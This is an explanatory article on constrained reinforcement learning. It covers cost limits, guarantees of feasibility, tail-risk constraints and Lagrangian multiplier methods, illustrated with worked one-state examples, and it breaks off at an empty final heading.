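# Constrained reinforcement learning: keeping policies within cost limits while they train

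## Constrained decision problems and what it means to stay feasible

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate cost below a fixed limit. The reward might be the number of parts a robot assembles in an hour, and the cost the number of times its arm hits something. The mathematical model for this, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), comes from control theory and operations research. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs covers a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while raising throughput. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to neural networks with thousands of parameters. Its motivating example is an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could, while learning, damage itself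 or the plant or hurt people working nearby.

### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the learner picks an action a. The learner then receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a start distribution μ. The learner chooses actions according to a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and random otherwise.

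Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so that with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The reward return of a policy is the expected discounted total:

J_r(π) = E( Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) )

The expectation runs over the start state, the policy's random choices and the environment's random moves. A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d. The cost return J_c(π) is the same sum with c in place of r, and the problem becomes:

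maximise J_r(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A policy is feasible if its cost return J_c(π) is at most the limit d, and the feasible set contains all such policies. A policy is strictly feasible if J_c(π) < d. The slack is d − J_c(π), which some papers call the budget or the constraint margin. With several costs, each has its own limit, and the policy must satisfy all of them.

In reinforcement learning, the learner isn't given the transition probabilities P, so it has to work from samples. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. It uses this record to estimate how good and how costly each action was, changes the policy's parameters a little, and repeats the process with the new policy. The policy after update k is the iterate π_k, and a training run is a sequence of iterates π_0, π_1, π_2, ....

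Most of the estimates in the middle of the loop are advantages. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected return from following the policy from s onwards. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). A positive reward advantage means the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage is defined the same way, with costs in place of rewards, so a positive value means the action has a higher expected cost than average.

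### An example with one state

The smallest problem in which reward and cost conflict has one state and two actions. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.25. With only one state, a policy is a single number p, the probability of "fast". Average reward and average cost per step both equal p, so the feasible policies run from p = 0 to p = 0.25, and the best is p = 0.25. A policy with p = 0.10 has slack of 0.15, and one with p = 0.40 exceeds the limit by 0.15. The advantage of "fast" is 1 − p and that of "slow" is −p, for both reward and cost, so shifting probability toward "fast" raises both equally.

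The limit here applies to the average cost per step, while J_c as defined above is a discounted total. Multiplying J_c(π) by 1 − γ gives a weighted average cost per step, because the weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.25 per step is equivalent to a limit of 25 on the discounted total. Papers use both conventions, so interpreting a reported value of d requires knowing which one applies.

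If a policy π(a | s) sees only the current state, it has to choose randomly to be optimal here. Always choosing "slow" earns nothing, and always choosing "fast" incurs four times the cost limit. A policy with a step counter could instead choose "fast" on every fourth step, but under mild conditions a CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the counter isn't needed.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

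Without a cost limit, dynamic programming solves a small known problem by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at each step given what follows. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that this can fail under a constraint. How much cost a policy can incur in one state depends on how much it incurs in all the others, so the best action can't be chosen separately for each state.

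The best policy can also depend on the start distribution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a two-state example. In the left state the learner can stay, which gives no reward, or move right, which gives +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. Starting in the right state gives +1 on both. Only the first step counts (γ = 0). Runs that start on the right therefore offset some moves from the left. If a share β of runs begins on the left, the best policy stays there with probability (2β − 1)/β whenever β is above one half, which is one third for β = 0.6 and three quarters for β = 0.8.

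The classical way out is to stop optimising over policies and optimise over how often each state and action occur. The occupancy measure of a policy is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

which is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1. Written this way, the returns become plain weighted sums: (1 − γ)J_r(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), and likewise for cost. Not every table of shares is possible, since the learner cannot be in a state without having started there or arrived from somewhere. For every state s the shares must satisfy a flow equation:

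Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is the contribution from starting there plus the contribution from arrivals. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy of some policy, which we can recover with π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). In states with no occupancy, the choice of action is free. The CMDP then becomes the problem of maximising Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) subject to the flow equations, x ≥ 0, and Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, with d in its per-step form. The objective and constraints are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the exact optimum. In the one-state example, the shares x(fast) and x(slow) add up to 1, x(fast) is at most 0.25, and the solver sets x(fast) to that limit.

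The geometry also explains why a cost limit can make a random policy necessary. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) show that the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, whose corners are exactly the deterministic policies. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so ordinary decision problems never need a random policy. A cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners between the old ones. In the one-state example, the solid is just the line from p = 0 to p = 1, and the limit cuts it at 0.25. Each further constraint can require more mixing, but the algorithm in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) computes optimal policies whose randomisation along any trajectory is limited by the number of constraints. Requiring a deterministic policy can lower the reward and also makes the problem harder to solve. The blog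 post proves that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

Linear programming becomes impractical for problems much smaller than controlling a robot. The program has one variable for every combination of state and action and, if episodes have a fixed length, for every time step as well. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that makes ten million variables. When the transition probabilities are unknown and the program must cover a range of plausible ones, Efroni and colleagues need a larger program whose size grows with the square of the number of states, which here means around a hundred billion variables. Continuous states must first be divided into a grid. Saldi (2018) proves in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the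 optimum of the gridded model converges to the true one as the grid gets finer, but a grid with just ten values for each of twelve joint readings has a trillion cells.

Neural networks add a further difficulty because changing one weight shifts the action probabilities in many states at once, whereas a linear program sets each occupancy separately, subject to the flow equations. The occupancies that a given network can produce need not form a convex set, and without convexity the guarantee of finding the best policy is lost. Training then relies on repeated sampling and updating, so it matters how the intermediate policies behave.

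### Grades of guarantee

Saying that a method "satisfies the constraints" can mean at least six different things. Solver families differ in which of these definitions they meet, and the differences are easiest to see in a run of the one-state example.

The weakest claim is that the final policy is feasible. This allows any violation before the last update, so a run that holds p at 1 for ten thousand updates and then settles at 0.25 still satisfies it.

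The next claim is that the average of the iterates is feasible. Many theoretical results make this claim about a mixture policy, which draws one of the iterates at random and runs it. Suppose p alternates between 0 and 0.5. The average cost is 0.25, exactly the limit, although every second iterate costs twice the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe the same pattern, in which a run that alternates between unsafe and overly cautious policies can score zero on the usual measure of violation. The claim ranks above final feasibility because it constrains the whole run, but it does not imply final feasibility. The last iterate of the alternating run may well be the one at 0.5, and an engineer who deploys that iterate instead of the mixture deploys an infeasible policy.

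Cost regret closes this loophole by refusing to let cautious iterates pay for costly ones. For a run of K iterates,

CostReg(K) = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

An iterate below the limit adds zero to cost regret, so over 1,000 updates the alternating run has a cost regret of 125 even though its signed total is zero. With more than one cost, *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) adds up the regrets, while Efroni and colleagues take the largest, so published figures with several constraints are not always comparable. A useful bound on cost regret grows more slowly than K. For two methods that re-solve a linear program before each episode, Efroni and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound doesn't show how far any particular iterate exceeds the limit,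 because one iterate at p = 1 adds 0.75 to the sum, the same as 75 iterates at p = 0.26.

Some guarantees limit how far every iterate can be from feasible. For example, Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update, the cost return exceeds d by at most a margin that shrinks as the permitted step gets smaller and grows steeply as γ approaches 1. How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of the margin. It also assumes exact advantages, whereas a real run estimates them from a finite batch.

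A guarantee can allow for sampling error by requiring that every iterate be feasible with high probability, say 95%. The probability is over the data drawn during training, so up to one run in twenty may contain an infeasible iterate. Such results need strong assumptions. Efroni and colleagues consider a 2020 method by Zheng and Ratliff impractical because it keeps every policy within its limits with high probability only if the transition probabilities are known, every state is reachable from every other, and the first policy is safe.

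These claims all concern J_c, which is an average over episodes, so a feasible policy can still exceed the limit in some episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which each step to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a step to the right ends both. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6, and about a third of episodes end with more than 5 units of damage. A policy under a hard limit of 5 goes left five times and then right, which gives the same expected reward with exactly 5 units of damage in every episode.

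The strictest grade is that the learner never visits an unsafe state, in training or afterwards. This changes the constraint itself as well as the guarantee. If "fast" in the one-state example counted as unsafe, only p = 0 would be allowed, and it earns no reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety constraint, from a limit on expected total cost to a limit that must hold with probability one at every step. The chance constraint lies between these two and requires the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to stay below some δ. An ordinary CMDP can enforce it if each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted, and the limit is set to δ, because the chance of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of visits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement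 Learning* (2026) stresses that the two formulations are not equivalent. A policy that enters the unsafe region in one episode out of a hundred and then stays there for a hundred steps has a visit probability of 0.01 and an expected cost of 1, so for any δ between 0.01 and 1 it meets the chance constraint but exceeds the CMDP's limit.

### During training or only at the end

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, distinguish between what they call safe exploration and safe convergence, two settings that they say the literature often conflates. Safe exploration requires the policy to be feasible throughout training, so every iterate must stay within the cost limit. Safe convergence requires only the final policy to be feasible.

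Whether a policy must stay feasible throughout training or only at convergence depends on whether its intermediate versions can do harm when they run. A simulated arm can hit a simulated wall a million times and use up only computing time, so feasibility at convergence is enough. Milosevic and colleagues put the fine-tuning of language models for harmlessness in the same class. When training takes place on real equipment or with real users, each intermediate policy affects whoever encounters the system at that point. Müller and colleagues give the example of a drone or car learning on a track, where driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one. For planetary exploration and healthcare, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and considers constraints that hold at every time step, even during learning.

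For systems between a simulator and a planetary rover, the right grade of feasibility depends on how harm adds up. If the cost is electricity drawn against a monthly allowance, days of low use offset days of high use, so a feasible average is the right requirement. Gearbox wear accumulates and is not reversed, so cost regret is closer to the actual harm. For injuries, neither sum is much use, and feasibility has to be checked at each iterate or each step.

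## Setting the cost, the limit and the starting policy

Before choosing a solver, an engineer has to decide what quantity to limit, where to set the limit, how much margin to leave below it, and which policy to start from. A solver can only enforce the constraint it is given, and a guarantee that every policy produced during training stays within the limit fails if the first policy already exceeds it.

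### Expected cost or the tail

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost even if its cost varies widely between episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, so it meets a limit of 25, as does a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode. The two are equally acceptable if the cost is energy, but not if a cost of 250 means a wrecked robot arm.

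Lowering the limit on expected cost is not a reliable way to keep every episode within the original limit. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a coin flip first adds a cost of, say, 25 or nothing. The learner can then take an action that earns a reward and costs another 25. Under an expected limit of 25, a policy that ignores the flip can take this action half the time, but a quarter of its episodes then cost 50. To rule those episodes out, the expected limit has to drop to 12.5, where the policy never takes the action and earns nothing. A policy that keeps a running total can take the action only when the coin added nothing, which earns the same expected reward as the first policy and keeps every episode within 25.

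Another option is to limit the tail of the cost distribution. Let C be the cost of a single episode and ℓ a cap on it. A tail constraint requires P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε, so at most a fraction ε of episodes may exceed the cap. In finance this is called a value-at-risk constraint. One way to enforce it is to assign each episode a new cost of 1 if it exceeds the cap and 0 otherwise, and to limit the expected value of this new cost to ε. This is an ordinary CMDP again, but it gives the learner few violations to learn from. With ε = 0.02 and a policy at the limit, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two that exceed the cap.

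A stricter version, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), limits the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, so it accounts for the size of overruns as well as their frequency. With a cap of 25 and ε = 0.1, the policy that costs 250 in every tenth episode satisfies the plain tail constraint but fails the CVaR version, because its worst tenth of episodes costs 250 on average. CVaR estimates also depend on only a few episodes when ε is small.

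Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the tail constraint with a condition on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of C, which they can estimate from the whole batch. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any λ > 0:

P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

With λ = ℓ − μ, the left side becomes the probability of reaching the cap. It is at most ε whenever the right side is, and rearranging that requirement gives

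(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², together with μ ≤ ℓ

For ε = 0.02, the factor in front of σ² is 49, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the cap. The policy that costs 0 or 250 has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 75. The inequality bounds its probability of reaching 250 by 75² / (75² + 225²) = 0.1, which is the true value, so no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for every distribution.

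For most distributions, though, the bound is very conservative. In the one-state example with episodes of 100 steps and a cap of 25, limiting the expected cost to 25 allows p = 0.25, but about 45% of episodes then exceed the cap. Reducing that share to 2% requires a p of about 0.17, which gives an expected reward of 17 per episode. The Cantelli condition requires a p of about 0.07, which lowers the expected reward to 7.

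A solver built for expected costs can estimate the mean directly, but the variance also requires the expected square of an episode's total cost. If an episode has cost y so far, a further cost c raises the square from y² to (y + c)², an increase of c² + 2yc. Canary uses this increase as a second per-step cost, which sums to the square of the total over the episode (discounting only changes the weights). Since the second cost depends on y, the learner's state must include the running total. With both quantities expressed as expected costs, Canary can use trust-region updates similar to those of constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues.

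Canary gives a steadier estimate of the constraint than CVaR. Tangri and Calliess show that the estimate's relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the true value) scales as 1/(εN) for CVaR and 1/(fN) for Canary, where N is the number of episodes and f is the share of episodes with any cost. If every episode has some cost and ε = 0.02, the relative variance is fifty times larger for CVaR, up to constants. If costs are rare, f is also small and most of Canary's advantage disappears.

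In three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02 and 30 runs each, Canary exceeded the cap in 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of episodes on average. In the first task, in which a four-legged robot has to run on a limited energy budget, Canary earned much less reward than CPO with the 0-or-1 charge (81 against 203), which exceeded the cap in 3.0% of episodes. In the second task, which involves steering past hazards, a CVaR version of CPO kept as many runs within the 2% threshold as Canary did (87%) and earned a reward of 6.4, compared with Canary's 4.0. These averages cover only the second half of training, so they give no evidence about the early iterates.

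Canary didn't meet its own condition in the first two tasks. The mean cost typically ended 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the cap instead of the required seven, and violations stayed under 2% only because the real distributions were less extreme than the worst case behind the inequality. Assuming a normal distribution would have underestimated violations by a much larger factor than the inequality overestimated them. At 6.1 standard deviations, a normal distribution implies an overrun in roughly one episode in a billion, and the observed rate was about two million times higher.

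### Whether the limit should be zero

The strictest option allows no unsafe events, and an ordinary CMDP can express it with a cost limit of zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that each episode has zero cost with probability one.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that zero is the only sensible limit where any cost is a catastrophe. Most benchmark studies allow a positive expected cost, such as the 25 that is common in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. They object that no collision is acceptable for a robot working next to people, and that a positive limit mixes up the problem statement with a tuning parameter, because people choose whichever value makes training work on a given task.

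To test the second point, Wagner and colleagues ran ten existing methods with cost limits of zero and 15. On the easier tasks, the methods used up the allowance of 15 and became less safe, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. A solver that is allowed a cost of 15 can be expected to use it, so the loss of safety alone proves little. The small gain in reward is better evidence that the higher limit was a poor trade on these tasks.

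Many costs do have acceptable levels, as Wagner and colleagues accept for wear and resource consumption. A factory can specify how much gearbox wear it will tolerate per shift, and a warehouse can decide how often its robots may block an aisle. A limit of zero on such costs would often keep the machine from moving at all. The engineer has to derive the limit from the application, before looking at the training curves. For example, Achiam and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 in a task where each bomb the learner picks up costs 1, which allows about one bomb every ten episodes.

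Batteries are harder to classify. Wagner and colleagues list a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out among the soft constraints, for which a positive limit on expected cost is appropriate. McMahan and Zhu argue the opposite using fuel, since a car needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average. Specifying the consequence of using too much energy resolves the disagreement. An expected limit is suitable if extra energy only adds to the bill, but a robot that would be stranded with an empty battery needs a cap on its running total of energy use in every episode.

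Very small positive limits are hard to check from samples. If a company tolerates one collision in a thousand episodes and each collision has a cost of 1, then d = 0.001. A policy that collides at exactly this rate produces no collisions in about nine out of ten batches of 100 episodes, so most updates have no direct information about the cost.

A limit of zero doesn't produce zero cost either. In Point Goal, where a simulated robot has to reach targets without touching hazards, Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, completed 68% of episodes without a violation, with an average cost of 18. CPO did so in 86% of episodes, but its average reward was −1.5, compared with 2.4 for SB-TRPO. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards at deployment and assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting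 where violations do no harm.

### Leaving a margin

A solver works with estimates, so a policy whose estimated cost is just under the limit may actually exceed it. The simplest way to leave a margin is to train with a lower limit d. Achiam and colleagues instead add the margin to the cost, which they call cost shaping. The solver then limits the expected total of c + Δ instead of c, where Δ is never negative.

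In their tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and Δ is the estimated probability that it will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. The estimate comes from a small neural network, which they retrain at each update. It looks 5 steps ahead for a simple point robot and 20 for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. If a robot drifts towards the boundary for 20 steps, with Δ at 0.5 on each, and then spends one step across it, its true cost is 1 but its shaped cost is at least 11. A robot that stays well away from the boundary incurs almost no extra cost, whereas a lower d would restrict both robots.

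Shaping also gives the learner a signal before a violation occurs, which helps when violations are rare. If the network underestimates the danger, the margin shrinks, but the shaped cost cannot fall below the true cost. The scale of Δ still needs care. In one task with a limit of 0.2 and episodes of 500 steps, Achiam and colleagues multiplied Δ by 0.01. Without that scaling, an average Δ of 0.01 per step would have come to about nine times the limit.

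"Constrained Policy Optimization" includes an ablation that compares the true cost returns of CPO trained with and without shaping. CPO came close to satisfying the limit without shaping, and adding shaping almost completely made up for the remaining approximation errors. The ablation compares shaping only with having no margin, so it doesn't show whether a lower d would have worked as well. Most of the paper's other learning curves plot the shaped cost, so when one of those curves sits on the limit, the true cost is below it.

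### A feasible first policy

A guarantee that every iterate is feasible requires a feasible starting policy. Achiam and colleagues derive an idealised update, more cautious than the practical CPO update, which chooses the new policy so that an upper bound on its cost return stays within d. If the policy doesn't change, this bound equals the current cost return. A feasible policy can therefore stay as it is, so the update always has a solution, and every solution is feasible. Each later iterate is then feasible too, provided the first one was. In the one-state example, a run that starts at p = 0.40 has already broken the limit before the first update.

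Many proofs also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly feasible. It matters because many solvers combine reward and cost into a single objective, J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where the weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At the correct weight λ*, no policy scores higher than J_r(π*), the best reward among feasible policies. Now take a policy π̄ with slack ξ > 0. It scores J_r(π̄) + λ*ξ, and since this can't exceed J_r(π*),

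λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ

Slater's condition thus puts an upper bound on λ*, the weight that a solver has to find. In the one-state example, always choosing "slow" has a reward of 0 and slack of 0.25, and the best feasible reward is 0.25, so λ* is at most 1. It is exactly 1, because at that weight the reward and the cost of "fast" cancel out. As the slack shrinks, the bound rises and learning needs more data.

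With a limit of zero, no policy can have slack, so Slater's condition fails. In the example, every weight of 1 or more then makes "slow" optimal, and there is no ceiling on the weight. Some solvers raise the weight λ when the cost is above the limit and lower it when there is slack. Wagner and colleagues describe how these solvers can only raise λ under a zero limit, so the result depends heavily on its starting value.

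Slater's condition requires only that a strictly feasible policy exist, so the engineer still has to find one. Doing nothing is often safe. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle and incurs a cost for leaving a strip in the middle. Under a Lagrangian method, the robot stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Doing nothing isn't safe for a drone in the air or a car in traffic, so the network usually starts by learning to imitate an existing controller.

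If no such controller exists, the engineer can first train a policy in a simulator to minimize the cost alone. With a single expected cost, this is an ordinary unconstrained decision problem. For a small model with known transition probabilities, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that backward induction finds the policy with the lowest expected cost in time proportional to H·S²·A, for H steps, S states and A actions. If even that policy's expected cost exceeds d, no feasible policy exists, and the limit or the task has to change.

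A candidate policy from a simulator still needs testing on the real system, and short tests can mislead. The policy that has a one-in-ten chance of incurring a cost of 250 in each episode has a 12% chance of incurring no cost in 20 test episodes. It also helps to start with a policy whose estimated cost is below the limit d, because the true cost of a policy estimated at exactly d may well be higher.

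With two or more constraints, minimising each cost separately is no longer enough, because the best policy for one may be bad for another. Linear programming can still find a feasible randomised policy in a small known model with expected costs, but finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu's proof uses the classic hard problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the policy must add the next number to one of two costs, and each cost has a limit of half the total. For the list 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, both limits are 6, and the only feasible split puts the two threes together. A method that quickly found feasible deterministic policies would therefore also solve the splitting problem quickly.

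McMahan and Zhu state the result for limits on the running total. The argument also covers limits on expected cost, because nothing in the construction is random and so a deterministic policy's expected and actual costs are the same. A random policy avoids the difficulty under expected limits by flipping a fair coin at every step, which gives an expected cost of 6 on each side. Removing the randomness by always choosing the same side raises the cost there to 12, twice the limit. This matters where random behaviour is unwelcome, such as when a car is choosing lanes.

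Accepting a small excess over the limits makes the problem tractable again. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an algorithm for small known models with a fixed number of constraints. It finds a deterministic policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible one and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen ε. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. An engineer who can't accept any excess can lower every limit by ε first, provided some deterministic policy meets all the lowered limits.

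## Lagrangian methods: adjusting the penalty during training

The simplest way to train is a Lagrangian method, which raises the multiplier λ when the policy's cost return is above the limit and lowers it when the cost return is below. Lagrangian methods add only a few lines to an ordinary reinforcement learning program and are probably the most common solvers for CMDPs. They aim to meet the limit once training converges, but the policies before then often exceed it.

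### The two updates

The combined objective from the previous section is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

To see where this comes from, fix a policy and look for the λ that makes L smallest. For a feasible policy, J_c(π) − d is zero or negative, so the smallest value is J_r(π), at λ = 0. For an infeasible policy, L falls without bound as λ grows. A policy that maximises this smallest value must therefore be feasible and earn the most reward, so the constrained problem is the same as

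max over π of ( min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) )

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, and maximising L becomes an ordinary decision problem with reward r − λc. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on that. The slope of L in λ is −(J_c(π) − d), so a downhill step of size η, cut off at zero, gives the multiplier update:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(J_c(π_k) − d))

In each round of training, the learner estimates J_c from its latest batch and updates λ. It then updates the policy using the combined advantage A_r − λA_c instead of the reward advantage. In the one-state example, the combined advantage of "fast" is (1 − λ)(1 − p), so the policy update raises p when λ is below 1 and lowers it when λ is above 1.

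Dual descent solves the decision problem for the current λ, at least approximately, before changing λ. Primal-dual methods take a single gradient step on the policy between changes to λ, which takes much less computation. For neural networks, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) recommends dividing the objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise cause very large changes to the policy's parameters. It also recommends estimating future reward and future cost with separate networks, since λ may change too fast for a single network trained on r − λc to keep up.

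### Why a correct weight exists

The multiplier update solves for the policy first and then adjusts λ. This reverses the order of the maximum and the minimum above, which can change the answer. For any λ, the maximum of L over all policies is an upper bound on the best feasible reward, because L for the best feasible policy is at least that reward. The lowest of these upper bounds is the dual value, and the difference between it and the best feasible reward is the duality gap.

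*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero, a property called strong duality, if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. This isn't obvious, because J_r is not a concave function of the policy. The proof works with occupancy measures instead of policies. Let R(d) be the highest reward return achievable under a cost limit d, and take policies that are optimal at d₁ and d₂. The average of their occupancy measures is also a valid occupancy measure, because the flow equations are linear, so some policy produces it. Returns are weighted sums of occupancies, so this policy's reward and cost are the averages of the two policies' rewards and costs. R at the midpoint of d₁ and d₂ is therefore at least the average of R(d₁) and R(d₂). The same argument holds for unequal mixtures, so R is concave.

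A concave curve lies on or below its tangent lines. If λ* is the slope of the tangent at d, every policy satisfies

J_r(π) ≤ R(J_c(π)) ≤ R(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d)

Moving the last term to the left shows that L(π, λ*) never exceeds R(d), so the gap is zero. Slater's condition ensures that the curve has a tangent of finite slope at d. In the one-state example, R(d) = d for limits between 0 and 1, so λ* = 1. Because λ* is the slope, raising d by a small amount increases the reward by about λ* times that amount.

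Because a neural network can't represent every policy, the duality gap may be positive. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the error in the dual value is at most proportional to ε, with a factor that grows as γ approaches 1 and as the multiplier gets larger. They note that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't split its choices between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In their small grid-world experiment, where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge 99% of the time, coarser policies had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned the task.

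Strong duality means only that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. It doesn't bound the cost of the policies produced during training or guarantee that solving the decision problem at λ* yields the right policy. Paternain and colleagues' convergence theorem for dual descent has a similar limit, since it bounds the dual value after K updates but guarantees nothing about the policy itself.

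### A run that never settles

In the one-state example, L = p(1 − λ) + 0.25λ, so the best response is p = 1 when λ is below 1 and p = 0 when λ is above 1. Suppose dual descent starts at λ = 0.05 with a step size of 0.4. Each step with p = 1 exceeds the limit by 0.75 and raises λ by 0.3, while each step with p = 0 is 0.25 below the limit and lowers λ by 0.1.

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
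|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first four iterates violate the limit. After that, the iterates repeat an endless cycle of three with zero cost and one that violates the limit. The average cost and average reward over each cycle are both exactly 0.25, but no iterate reaches the optimum of p = 0.25.

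The policies meet the cost limit on average because λ accumulates the signed violations. As long as λ doesn't hit zero, summing the updates gives Σ(J_c(π_k) − d) = (λ_K − λ_0)/η. If λ hits zero, the sum is smaller. Here λ never exceeds 1.25, so the signed total never exceeds 3, and the average excess over K updates is at most 3/K. Cost regret, by contrast, is about 190 after 1,000 updates and grows in proportion to the number of updates.

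A smaller step size doesn't stop the oscillation. At 0.08, λ stays between 0.99 and 1.05 once it gets there, but p still jumps between 0 and 1 in the same pattern, and the run begins with 16 violating iterates instead of four. Müller and colleagues saw the same in simulation, where changing the step size altered how fast the policies oscillated but not how far.

This is why many theorems about Lagrangian methods concern only the mixture policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that using the mixture policy requires storing every network from the run, and that any one of them may violate the limit badly. Engineers usually deploy the last iterate instead. In the example, its cost is either 0 or 1, depending on when training stops.

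### Why no fixed weight is enough

If λ is fixed at λ* = 1 during training, L equals 0.25 for every p. The optimum maximises L, but so does every other policy, including p = 1.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. An agent patrols two regions with a base between them. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two options with a fair coin toss at every step is optimal. Suppose the agent instead maximizes a reward, earning 1 for each step at the base and a region's weight for each step in that region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger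 than the other, the agent stays in that region for good. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

Ties like this are common in CMDPs because often every optimal policy is stochastic. These policies maximise L at λ*, but some deterministic policy always does too.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making λ part of the state. They train a policy that takes λ as an input and maximises L for any value it receives. After deployment, the multiplier update keeps running, and the changes in λ make the policy switch between behaviours. They prove that every constraint is met on long-run average with probability one, and that the difference between the expected reward and the optimum is at most proportional to η. In the one-state example, updating λ at every step would produce one "fast" step followed by three "slow" ones, which is the step-counter policy from the first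 section. In a test that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

The approach suits costs such as electricity, where only the long-run total matters, but not collisions, because the policy alternates by design between exceeding the limit and staying below it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, from 2026, also adds the running constraint total to the state, but it uses a bounded bonus or penalty based on how each step changes that total, instead of a weighted reward.

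### Damping the multiplier

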